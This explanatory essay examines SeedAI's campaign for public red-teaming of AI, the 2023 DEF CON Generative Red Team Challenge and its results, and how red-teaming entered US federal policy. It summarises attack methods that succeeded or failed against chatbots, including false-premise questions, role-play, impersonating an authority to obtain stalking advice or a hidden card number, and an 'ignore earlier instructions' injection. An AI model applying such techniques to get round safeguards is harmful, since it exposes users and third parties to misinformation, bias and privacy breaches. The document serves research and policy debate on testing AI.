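# SeedAI's advocacy for public red-teaming as AI policy

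## What SeedAI is and why it wants the public to test AI

SeedAI is a nonprofit organisation in Washington, DC, that works on AI policy and on access to AI outside the main technology centres. Austin Carson founded it in 2021, after working as a congressional aide and then running the Washington office of the chipmaker Nvidia. Since 2023 SeedAI has argued for public red-teaming, in which people outside the companies that build AI systems, including people with no technical training, search those systems for faults. In August 2023 it co-organised the Generative Red Team Challenge (GRT Challenge), a public test of eight companies' models at the DEF CON hacker convention.

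### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix the faults. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" that played the United States. Computer security adopted the method, with specialists playing the attacker. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency that writes voluntary guidance on testing. Its security definition, quoted in VentureBeat's *Legions of DEF CON hackers will attack generative AI models*, covers only people "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary.

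A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, learns from text and answers in ordinary language. To red-team one, a tester types a request, reads the answer and changes the wording until the model produces something it should not, such as abuse of an ethnic group or private details from its training data. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), describes the usual exercise in four steps: organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can reduce that behaviour. SeedAI's proposal is about who should do the testing, though most of the dispute over it is about what happens to the evidence.

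### Carson's route to SeedAI

Carson studied journalism and first worked in Congress as press staff. In a 2022 Tech'ed Up interview, *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You*, he recalled that his first legislative director assigned him technology policy because he would not stop talking about it. He became legislative director for Representative Michael McCaul, then executive director of the think tank TechFreedom, and then spent three and a half years at Nvidia. According to Stanford HAI's short biography, *Austin Carson*, he set up Nvidia's government affairs operation in Washington and co-founded the Congressional Tech Staff Association.

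The idea for SeedAI came from a project in Florida. An Nvidia co-founder had made a large gift to the University of Florida, where he had studied, and the state and the university added their own money for AI teaching and research. Carson liked that the project combined a powerful computer, healthcare data with the legal agreements to use it, new teachers, and a curriculum that nearby colleges with fewer resources could share. He wanted to make it a template for other places, and told Tech'ed Up that a company was a poor base for the work because it needed balance among many public and private partners.

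He launched SeedAI in October 2021, according to The Bridge, a network for people in technology and politics. Its first tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Seedai Inc*, gives its purpose as creating AI resources across the country and a more diverse AI workforce, and does not mention red-teaming. SeedAI took up red-teaming in early 2023, after ChatGPT had made a language model widely available, and ran its first pilot that March with students from Houston Community College. The mission statement now in Charity Navigator's *Seedai Inc* includes "broad participation in AI development and governance". SeedAI thus added public testing to an older programme about who gets to share in AI, and its stated reasons for public testing reflect that history.

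The tax data on Siviq show how fast the organisation grew once it took up testing.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $87,380 | $14,717 | $72,663 |
| 2022 | $203,000 | $252,501 | $23,162 |
| 2023 | $1,486,325 | $1,881,027 | −$371,539 |
| 2024 | $2,586,716 | $2,338,182 | −$123,005 |

In 2021 SeedAI had no employees and three unpaid board members. In 2023, the year of the GRT Challenge, it spent almost $400,000 more than it took in. The public copy of its 2021 tax return withholds donors' names, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, has published its support for SeedAI. *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) records that Open Philanthropy recommended $1,610,178 in March 2025 for general support, including policy work on AI testing and evaluation. Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists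 an earlier $1.5 million for senior operations staff, events and a "policy shop" to develop policy and answer policymakers' requests.

SeedAI also had close ties to companies whose products it wanted the public to test. Carson came from Nvidia. The 2021 return lists a Jack Clark as board secretary, and the Jack Clark who co-founded the AI company Anthropic spoke at SeedAI's launch. Nvidia and Anthropic both supplied models for the GRT Challenge. These ties probably made it easier to get companies to take part. They are also a reason to look closely at what SeedAI did and did not ask of those companies.

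### The argument

SeedAI set out its case most fully in two submissions to the Senate. Carson, in *Written Comments*, addressed the second AI Insight Forum, one of the meetings on AI that the Senate leadership held in 2023. Denzel Wilson, SeedAI's grassroots programme manager, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on employment in September 2024. With Carson's earlier interviews, these yield an argument with four premises:

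1. People use language models in plain language, so people without special training can test them. Red-teaming has usually called for specialist skills, Wilson (2024), in *Testimony of Denzel Wilson*, told the senators, but a plain-language interface lowers the barriers "dramatically".
2. Whether a model's answer does harm depends on context, and a small group of similar people lacks much of that context. A SeedAI video in Quorum's *Building AI Across America* (2022), a talk by Carson, warned of harm to people who "don't look, act, or sound like those who made it".
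3. A larger and more varied group of testers therefore finds more faults. Wilson put this without qualification: the larger and more diverse the group, the better.
4. People who test AI also gain skills and a say in policy. Carson wanted testing events to show students new careers and to give the public enough knowledge to take part in debates on AI.

Untrained people with only a chat window can find some faults using plain language, but many kinds of test are out of their reach. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks by method. Only 20 relied on people alone to write prompts and judge the answers. The others used AI to help, ran automated searches that altered a prompt until a safeguard broke, or attacked one part of the system, for instance by poisoning its training data. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages that models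 handle poorly, which supports SeedAI's view because a speaker of such a language needs no technical training to try the same.

Carson told Tech'ed Up that bias in data mostly reflects bias in society, and that the makers of a system matter because of what they know, or don't know, about its effects on others. The host, Niki Christoff, gave the example of LinkedIn repeatedly sending her unsolicited advice for women on negotiating a raise, which she found offensive. Carson replied that she represented many women who felt the same, and that unless such people helped make these systems, the complaint would probably stay "in the requests pile".

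The example also shows that testers both find faults and help decide what counts as one. A developer could regard the career advice as a success. Feffer and colleagues distinguish harms people disagree about, such as hate speech, from harms nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private data. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind. A broad public can contribute most on disputed harms, because specialist expertise can't settle what a community finds degrading. A skilled attacker may be more useful than a crowd for finding data leaks.

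The claim that more varied testers find more faults has the weakest support. Wilson offered no comparison of a mixed group with a uniform one of the same size. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including the GRT Challenge, and found that crowds with little time tended to test where they could succeed quickly. In one case, testers kept returning to the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Crowd workers and event visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, whereas expert testing before release ran for six or seven months in two of the cases. A large crowd with the same short time and the same incentive may keep finding the same faults. Organisers can counter this through rules and scoring. AI Village, the hacker group that hosted the GRT Challenge, announced a points system meant to spread the testing over many harms. Feffer and colleagues also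 describe giving a crowd open-ended instructions, more time and resources, and subject experts to help assess its findings, a combination that none of the six exercises tried.

Students can learn how a model fails even at an event that turns up nothing new for its developer. Wilson offered his own career as evidence that such opportunities matter. After losing an oil and gas job in the pandemic, he enrolled at Houston Community College, became the first graduate of its applied AI degree, and joined SeedAI in 2023. By the time he testified, SeedAI had given more than $90,000 in small grants through nine colleges and universities. Singh and colleagues, who criticise public red-teaming on other grounds, agree that the events teach people to live with AI models and stay alert to their failures. But high attendance is evidence only that the events educate people, not that they make AI safer.

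Wilson told the subcommittee that public red-teaming adds to "robust internal testing" rather than replacing it. He said it can reveal more about harms tied to demographics and lived experience, which is the claim that the argument from context supports best.

### What Carson asked government for

Carson wanted to move beyond single events that depended on companies' cooperation. He proposed a testing platform built on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The platform would be "cloud-agnostic", meaning it would work on any provider's servers. Universities and community groups could adapt it, add lessons and run their own tests online. Carson wrote that SeedAI and its partners were already building on their DEF CON work in this way, so he was asking policymakers to back a project under way.

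Carson expected such tests to lead to public leaderboards ranking models on how safe they are and how well they fit people's values. He hoped that competition would direct the open-source community's energy towards safety, and that the rankings would capture more of "the range of Americans' concerns". But he proposed no rule for deciding whose judgement counts when testers disagree, which ranking models on disputed harms would require.

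The expensive request was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan for shared infrastructure that would give researchers and students computing power, data, testing tools and technical support. A federal task force had put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Carson thought this was probably too low. He wanted Congress to provide all the money at the start, outside the normal annual funding process, as it had for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act. He thought the NAIRR could help with testing by giving outsiders structured access to models and letting companies, agencies and researchers share information in confidence. If some models proved too risky to release openly, it could also be a semi-public place to study them.

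Government moved part of the way. The National Science Foundation launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with 12 other federal agencies and 26 partners outside government. Wilson told the Senate that September that the full version still lacked money, and asked for passage of the CREATE AI Act, which would authorise it. (He closed by asking for $2.6 billion a year, a slip: earlier in the same testimony he gave the task force's figure for all six years.)

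Of all Carson's proposals, his last institutional one, a "National AI Advisory Committee 2.0", came closest to specifying where the public's findings should go. He expected independent auditors to do much of the work of understanding advanced AI, and wanted the committee to bring together their findings, developers' disclosures and the results of government inquiries. A wider range of community members would sit on the committee and help steer research and regulation.

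### From finding faults to holding companies to account

For a tester's discovery to change a product, someone has to check and record it, and the developer has to receive it and act on it. Outsiders also need a way to tell whether the fix worked, and there has to be a consequence if the developer does nothing. SeedAI's argument covers the discovery but not these later steps. Carson wrote that public tests find weaknesses that "can directly inform safety work at AI labs", which leaves the labs to decide whether to act on them.

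Feffer and colleagues show that much can go wrong after testers find a problem. All six of their cases exposed harmful or risky behaviour, but no developer decided against releasing the model. The organisers published specific examples of what they had found in only half the cases. Developers often left out the details of their fixes, so outsiders could seldom judge whether a problem had gone away. A company's own team will probably never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team might recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it.

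The underlying problem is that organisations use "red-teaming" for activities with different aims, methods and standards of success. Feffer and colleagues question whether such a vague practice can support regulation. They call treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk "security theater", but they don't dismiss the practice itself, and write that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Six publicised exercises are a small sample, and companies may do more in private than they disclose. The missing follow-up is still a serious difficulty for SeedAI, because members of the public can check only what a company makes public.

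Singh and colleagues object to the method as well as to its aftermath. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, and ARVA had helped to host the GRT Challenge, so this criticism comes from inside the movement. They argue that prompting a model shows how it behaves but leaves out the organisation that built it and the society that uses it. Older forms of red-teaming examined both, much as researchers studying the *Challenger* disaster examined NASA's routines as well as the spacecraft. They give an example from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers in the Nazi era. Any user could see that something was wrong. The cause, as most observers understood it, was a hidden step that added diversity terms to users' requests to correct another bias. A tester could have reported the pictures, but would have needed access to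 the company to find out who had approved that step and what checks it had passed.

Singh and colleagues add that public events let people judge only systems that companies have already built. By then the developer has settled the data, the purpose and most of the design. They ask whether the public at these events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used", and they want organisers to obtain accountable responses to what participants find.

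SeedAI has a partial reply to the complaint about finished systems. Wilson called red-teaming an entry point and asked for wider participation, and the computing power and training that SeedAI sought would let communities build their own AI. Carson planned to pair testing with work on local uses at an event in Tulsa. None of this would give the public a say in decisions inside the largest companies. The leaderboards have a similar limit, because a platform centred on open-source models would put pressure on the developers of those models. A company that keeps its model closed could stay off the list.

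The advisory committee might have partly closed the gap by keeping attention on findings and passing them to regulators, but Carson gave it no power to require developers to respond. Neither he nor Wilson asked Congress to make companies publish or respond to public test results, fix the faults or delay a release.

Carson's experience of Washington may explain the omission. In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Carson (2025) described a three-year effort to have the military study the risks of several language models interacting. He advised starting from a narrow question and warned that new government functions are hard to create where private industry is already active. The provision eventually passed, and he later learned that the defence research agency DARPA had already begun such a programme. He credited the years of pressure, although he said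 nobody at the agency had told him about it. Public testing without a duty to respond also relies on pressure, in this case on companies that may lose money by delaying or changing a product.

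## How the 2023 DEF CON test worked and what it found

### The pilots

SeedAI and its partners ran two small trials of the format before DEF CON. The first was the workshop with Houston Community College students on 11 March 2023 at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. AI Village's announcement, *Prompt Detective at SXSW!*, invited people of any background to learn how language models work and then try to make them misbehave. The programme covered prompt injection, which is input written to make a model disregard its operator's instructions, and models' tendency to present falsehoods as fact.

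Both SeedAI and Sven Cattell, the mathematician who founded AI Village, describe the workshop as their work. Wilson told the Senate that SeedAI held it after working out what a public red team would look like in practice. In Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' announcement of the August results, Cattell called the workshop "the first prototype I designed". O'Brien reported that Cattell and Carson had both "helped lead" it in *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023). Cattell has the better claim to the design, since AI Village advertised the workshop and named no other organiser in its announcement. SeedAI probably supplied the students, as it did in August.

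The idea predates both claims. In 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, then head of AI ethics at Twitter, helped bring AI Village a "bias bounty", a contest that rewarded people for finding bias in an algorithm. A year later Cattell set up image generators at a DEF CON stand and showed visitors how to break them, as he recalls in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. The Austin workshop added interest from government. Carson told O'Brien that conversations there grew into a proposal to test language models against the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of White House principles on issues such as bias, privacy and safety.

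SeedAI hosted the second pilot at Howard University in Washington, probably on 19 July. Oremus (2023) gave that date in the Washington Post only a few weeks after the event, while Wilson dated it to June. A few dozen students and amateurs tested Open Assistant, an open-source chatbot that was easier to break than the commercial models to be used at DEF CON. One team got it to reveal private medical information. Another got it to guess that a job candidate named Juan would have weaker "interpersonal skills" than one named Ben. Two other contestants tried to get a biased hiring decision, first by asking outright and then by inventing a ten-minute deadline, but failed both times.

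### Who did what

AI Village hosted the August event. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that Chowdhury co-founded to assess AI products, led the design of the challenges, in what she called "equal partnership" with the companies, the White House and civil society groups. The companies therefore helped set the tests for their own products. Scale AI, known for labelling training data, built the testing platform. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and Microsoft also took part.

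SeedAI mainly helped by bringing people to the test. Wilson said it worked from early 2023 with federal bodies such as the National Science Foundation and with the Congressional AI Caucus. It also paid for students to travel, and the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 220 students from 18 states "flown in by SeedAI", about a tenth of all participants. Wilson described the same 220 as students and entrepreneurs, and shared the credit with Houston Community College and Black Tech Street, a group that develops Black-owned technology business in Tulsa. Black Tech Street said it led more than 60 residents of the city's Greenwood district to Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post for the White House science office, counted 16 community colleges.

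Wilson also credited SeedAI "and our partners" with getting the companies to provide their models. CyberScoop's report from the event, *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, gives more of the credit to the White House, whose involvement was needed to convince the firms. SeedAI, then a two-year-old nonprofit, would have struggled to bring these competitors together on its own.

### One participant's session

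About 2,500 people had lined up in the corridors before the doors opened on Friday 11 August. *DefCon Chronicles*, an attendee's account from e-Discovery Team, describes waits of an hour or more. Each participant received a sign-up code and a 50-minute session at one of 156 Chromebooks. The laptops had no open internet connection, only a local copy of Wikipedia for checking facts.

The screen showed a *Jeopardy!*-style board with 21 challenges. In some, participants had to obtain something the model was supposed to protect, such as a hidden credit card number or administrator rights at a fictitious company. In others, they had to get the model to state a falsehood about law, politics, economics or geography, or to disparage a group's worth. One challenge was to get a harmful answer in another language that the model would not give in English. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands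 of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) reports that a false claim about a historical political figure earned 20 points and bias against a group earned 50.

The organisers' slides link the challenges to four of the Blueprint's five principles: safety and effectiveness, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, and notice and explanation. The organisers said the challenges reinforced all five, but no challenge addresses the fifth, access to a human alternative to an automated system. A conversation with a chatbot could hardly test that principle.

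Each participant chose a challenge and typed to a model without knowing which company had made it. Participants who believed an attempt had worked submitted the conversation with an explanation, and a panel of independent judges awarded the points. Anyone could queue again for another session. Ben Bowman, a cybersecurity student who said he had never used AI before, got the credit card number by confusing the model about who he was, and he led the scoreboard for a while. Ray Glower, a student from Iowa, posed as a private investigator and received detailed advice on following someone. The three highest scorers each won an Nvidia graphics card worth about $4,500.

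Judges sometimes disagreed about what counted as a failure. In one challenge, participants tried to make a model state that some people are less valuable than others. CyberScoop describes an attendee who got a model to rank doctors above other professions. Some judges thought this was not a failure because the answer described a profession's value to society. Chowdhury, who was also judging, thought it did rank people, because "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly".

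The first day also had technical problems. *DEF CON 31 AIV Post Mortem* (2024), by one of the platform's main maintainers, records slow responses between noon and 2:30 pm and a complete network outage of about 15 minutes later that afternoon. Staff gave some single-use sign-up codes to several people, which caused registration errors. The companies' models worked reliably, and the maintainer counted only 64 server errors among about 27,000 requests to them that day. But slow connections reduced the number of attempts participants could make in their 50 minutes, so scores from Friday afternoon are not quite comparable with later ones.

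### The totals

Over two and a half days, the platform logged 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. The messages include the models' replies, so participants typed about half of them, or roughly 37 each. They submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, a little over a third of the total, and 2,702 were accepted.

Two figures on the slides do not follow from these totals. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 divided by 6,384 is 42.3%. The higher rate would require about 5,953 submissions, some 430 fewer than the slides report. Perhaps the rest were ungraded or the organisers had thrown them out, but the slides include no explanation. They also give an average of 3.82 conversations per user, while the totals yield 7.8. The slides are labelled "initial data", and the raw counts are safer to use than the averages.

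ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* mistakenly gives 2,702 as the total number of submissions, when it is the number accepted. A reader who applies the article's success rates to that figure will undercount both attempts and successes.

### Which attacks worked

Humane Intelligence published the main analysis, a transparency report, in April 2024. Victor Storchan, Ravin Kumar, Rumman Chowdhury, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and Sven Cattell wrote it, none of whom were in SeedAI's leadership. The table lists the acceptance rates that ITPro Today took from the report and the number of conversations given in the organisers' slides.

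| Challenge | What the participant had to obtain | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad math | A wrong calculation | 1,668 | 76% |
| Geographic misinformation | A claim that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| Credit card | A hidden card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Network security | Administrator rights at a fictitious company | 1,378 | More than half |
| Legal misinformation | An invented or misstated US law | 435 | 45% |
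| Overcorrection | Unequal treatment caused by a fix for bias | 191 | 40% |
| Demographic negative biases | A claim that one group is worth less | 773 | 24% |
| Human rights violations | An excuse for an abuse such as forced child labour | 529 | 20% |

The percentages are shares of what participants chose to submit. A participant who got nowhere could drop the conversation and try another challenge, and the failed attempt would not count. The 76% for bad math therefore does not mean that the models got three out of four math problems wrong. The rates also describe models from August 2023, which their makers have since replaced, so they do not show how current systems behave.

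Models were better at refusing offensive requests than at getting facts right. Participants had the most success when they built a false statement into an ordinary question. One asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy. Qatar is not the biggest producer, but the chatbot accepted the premise and wrote about the country's large reserves of ore. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known form of prompt injection, failed in all 580 attempts.

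Role-play gave mixed results. ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted familiar scripts, such as a request to speak as an evil twin. But OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces the report's findings, lists role-play and story-writing among the successful strategies, along with posing as an authority on the subject. The most likely explanation is that the companies had trained their models against scripts already circulating online, but a new story could still work.

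This suggested to the authors that an innocent user may steer a model into a false answer the same way a hacker does, because people tell chatbots about themselves and their opinions. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. That is plausible, but the contest could not measure it, because every participant was trying to cause a failure. A practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed that November said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." The authors also found that models did not push hostile users to further extremes the way some social media systems had. In most cases the answers were about as harmful as the requests, and in a few they calmed the exchange.

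For SeedAI, these results are good evidence that a tester can find faults using only plain language. Bowman did so on his first try, while a security researcher with 20 years of experience in hacking contests told CyberScoop that he "kind of struggled". Skill still helped, though. The winner, Cody Ho, was a Stanford computer science student specialising in AI, and the organisers accepted 21 of his 24 submissions, twice the average rate.

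### What the organisers could and could not measure

The results pool eight systems of different kinds. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied a model wrapped in extra filters. Nvidia was in the second group, and its *Strength in Numbers* announced that the company would bring NeMo Guardrails, its tool for restricting what a model can do. CyberScoop reported that at least one model was "naked", with few safeguards or none. The data did not identify the vendor of each answer, so a pooled failure rate of 50% could mean that every model failed half the time, or that four always failed and four never did. Those situations call for different remedies. The transparency report defends the mixture as "largely representative" of what users could find in the market, which justifies testing all eight but does not help a reader who wants to know which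 safeguards worked.

The contest also did not measure how often any fault occurs. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer may be a fluke. The transparency report says that collecting data on this scale helps to separate systemic harms from rare ones. AI Village was more sceptical when it announced its next contest in 2024. It wrote that single samples "can tell you where to look" but do not amount to a proper evaluation, because a developer can dismiss each one as statistically irrelevant. To show a tendency, a tester has to collect a representative set of cases and count the failures, which participants chasing points had no reason to do. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, listed by tl;dr sec, Cattell called his own event the "misnamed Generative Red Team", arguing that bias testing has no adversary.

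Agreements with the companies narrowed the research further. Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31* said researchers could apply for data with the obvious clues to each model's owner removed. They had to show their papers to the stakeholders by 10 January 2024, publish nothing before 10 February, and delete every copy of the data by 15 February. The organisers promised a full public release that August. The terms let stakeholders read papers in advance but did not mention a right to block them. The deletion requirement still made it hard for researchers to answer critics from the original data before the public release. Humane Intelligence eased this problem when it put the dataset online, though the transparency report calls the data "semi-public".

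The official analysis was also close to the companies it covered. Its authors included employees of Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, and every partner could review the text before publication. The authors say they worked independently. Including company staff was useful because they know how developers test models in private, but readers could not check whether the partners' review had softened the text.

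"We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell, one of the organisers, told CyberScoop, adding that it had been hard to get the companies there at all. Oremus reported that the secrecy was also meant to give companies several months to fix faults before the public learned of them. Computer security researchers often accept such delays, but they expect a fix in return. Chowdhury had promised O'Brien "a direct pipeline to give feedback to companies", but the published summary and key findings of the transparency report identify no fix that any company made.

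### Whether varied testers found different faults

Testing SeedAI's claim that a more varied group finds more faults requires knowing who the testers were. Sources conflict on whether the organisers collected this information. The announcement a week before the event promised an optional survey of gender, race, education and experience. Two weeks after the event, Shivaram (2023) reported for NPR, in *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, that the organisers had collected no demographic information. Her report is the better evidence because the announcement described only a plan. The organisers' slides contain no demographic breakdown either. Most likely they dropped the survey or got nothing usable from it.

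The survey would not have settled the matter anyway. Answers were to be voluntary and unverified, and the organisers had said they would not link repeat sessions by the same person. No one recruited a more uniform group for comparison, either.

Participants' choice of challenges gives some indirect evidence, and it does not favour SeedAI. Four challenges seem to depend most on a tester's background: bias against groups, stereotypes, overcorrection and inconsistencies between languages. Together they drew 2,098 conversations, fewer than the 2,350 for the credit card puzzle alone. Points for bias were high, but participants evidently preferred a puzzle with one definite answer.

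Individual cases are more encouraging. Kelsey Davis, a Black entrepreneur from Tulsa, posed as a white student who wanted to attend a historically Black college, and the chatbot's advice relied on stereotypes about running and dancing. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from MIT, compared answers in English and his native German and found that the models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flattering text that left out the man's role in passing segregation laws. Moreno noticed the omission because he knew the history. But the political misinformation challenge asked for a false statement that a judge could check on Wikipedia, so an omission is hard to score.

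An earlier contest comes closer to comparing outsiders with specialists. Chowdhury told Oremus that her team at Twitter had already examined the company's image software for race and gender bias when outsiders in the 2021 bounty found that it cropped people in wheelchairs out of photographs. But the outsiders added testing time as well as different life experiences, so the example doesn't show which led to the discovery.

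The organisers could answer that they never set out to run an experiment. In *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury told the DEF CON audience that they had built the event to enlarge the community of people who can evaluate language models. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that Humane Intelligence's researchers called public red-teaming no substitute for other measures and noted that this contest covered only text. By the organisers' standard, the event achieved a good deal, since several members of the Tulsa group told Shivaram that it gave them a better idea of how to think about AI in their own careers. But Wilson testified to senators that SeedAI had also aimed to demonstrate that more diverse testers make AI "more resilient, reliable, and trustworthy", and the contest produced no data that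 could show this.

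## How far public red-teaming entered federal policy

Between May 2023 and July 2024, the Biden administration endorsed red-teaming in announcements, company pledges, an executive order and guidance from NIST. It mostly had in mind testing by companies' own teams and outside experts. It also encouraged testing by the general public, which NIST included in its guidance, but never required it. Even expert testing stayed largely voluntary. The strongest requirement, that some developers report their test results to the government, lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

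### The DEF CON announcement and the company pledges

The White House announced the DEF CON test on 4 May 2023, the day Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It named seven developers that had voluntarily agreed to let "thousands of community partners and AI experts", including non-specialists, evaluate their models. Officials also named AI Village and Scale AI, but not SeedAI.

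The announcement stressed the value of testing independent of government and developers, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) helped to design the event's challenges, as Mislove wrote in the office's post of 29 August, and so did the companies. In May the White House had promised "critical information to researchers and the public", but by late August the organisers intended to give the companies the data and publish a full report later, and they only hoped to open the data to approved researchers.

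On 21 July, three weeks before the event, the administration published a broader set of promises. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had signed them, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and three of its eight commitments determine who tests and who learns the results:

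- **Red-teaming (commitment 1).** Companies would test models internally and externally, "drawing on independent domain experts". The subjects ranged from biological weapons and hacking to bias and discrimination.
- **Outside reports (commitment 4).** Companies accepted that weaknesses could remain after red-teaming. They promised "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for outsiders who disclosed such weaknesses responsibly.
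- **Publication (commitment 6).** Companies would publish a report on each major new model. It would include the results of the adversarial testing they had used to judge whether the model was fit for release, though they could withhold details of dangerous capabilities.

The fourth commitment came closest to what SeedAI wanted, since a company could meet it by holding a contest like the GRT Challenge. But a company could also meet it by adding its AI products to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. Such programmes usually attract skilled researchers, so a company could comply without inviting untrained people to test its products.

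The pledges were also narrow. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any yet released, and the White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier. They did not cover the systems people were already using, which were the ones tested at DEF CON. PBS noted that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations.

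In his August post, Mislove came closer to SeedAI's argument than any other federal official. He named SeedAI as one of the organisers and called the event a "prototype" for future tests of language models. He wrote that people "with different backgrounds and expertise" must test these systems continuously, and he expected outside red-teaming to become a key way to hold AI companies accountable. The post imposed no obligations. Mislove also wrote that the event had shown outside red-teaming to be effective at finding novel risks, although the organisers were still analysing the results.

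### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as organised testing to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with its developer. Under the definition, dedicated "red teams" using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing. That wording treats specialists as the typical testers but leaves room for a public event to qualify. The flaws covered include discriminatory outputs, the kind of harm that a broad public can most help to identify.

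Biden gave three main instructions on red-teaming.

The first went to NIST, which had 270 days to write guidelines that would help developers red-team their models, especially "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. NIST was also to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available. By contrast, universities and community groups would themselves run the platform Carson proposed.

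Under the second instruction, the Commerce Department was to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of these models report to the federal government. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their results from red-teaming based on NIST's guidelines and describe what they had done to improve safety. Before the guidelines existed, they had to report any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence events, and models' ability to copy themselves.

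The reporting clause was firmer than anything Carson or Wilson had asked Congress for. It legally required companies to report test results to the government, but it did not require anyone to publish them. The interim list of four dangers left out bias, and a company had nothing to report on any danger it had not tested for. A member of the public who had found a fault at an event like DEF CON gained no right to learn what happened to it.

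The third instruction concerned the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, was to recommend ways for them to arrange external testing, including red-teaming of generative AI, and independent checks of vendors' claims. An agency could follow that advice by hiring a contractor. Where a federal use of AI affected people's rights or safety, the office was also to require minimum practices, including public consultation where appropriate, which gives people a say in how an agency uses a system but does not involve them in testing it.

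### The general public in NIST's guidance

Biden had also asked NIST for a companion on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance on handling AI risks that it had issued in January 2023. NIST published the companion in July 2024 and numbered it AI 600-1. In an appendix to this document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency lists four types of red-teaming that "may be appropriate, depending on the use case":

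| Type | Who tests |
|---|---|
| General public | Ordinary users, who need not be AI or technical experts |
| Expert | Specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity |
| Combination | Experts and members of the public together |
| Human and AI | An AI system working with specialists or non-specialists |

NIST's entry on the general public reads much like a description of the DEF CON event and matches SeedAI's case for public red-teaming. Participants bring "their own lived experiences and perspectives", they may get instructions and materials for tasks that could provoke harmful behaviour, and the exercise can work better with large groups. NIST also wrote that demographically diverse teams can help find flaws in the different settings where people will use a system.

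NIST attached conditions that Wilson's testimony lacked. It wrote that, for the best results, a red team should have expertise in the subject and understand the social and cultural setting. Organisations should analyse the findings further before acting on them. In the combined type, experts could verify or rework prompts written by the public, which would address some of the weaknesses of a crowd working alone. NIST's references include the paper by Feffer and colleagues, who had suggested supporting a crowd with subject experts.

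The appendix also recommends ways of involving the public that avoid two weaknesses of the DEF CON format. Field tests with large groups of users under realistic conditions can help estimate how likely a harm is, which a contest for points cannot do. Focus groups and small user studies can involve people before the developer has settled the design. Singh and colleagues had complained that public red-teaming comes too late for that.

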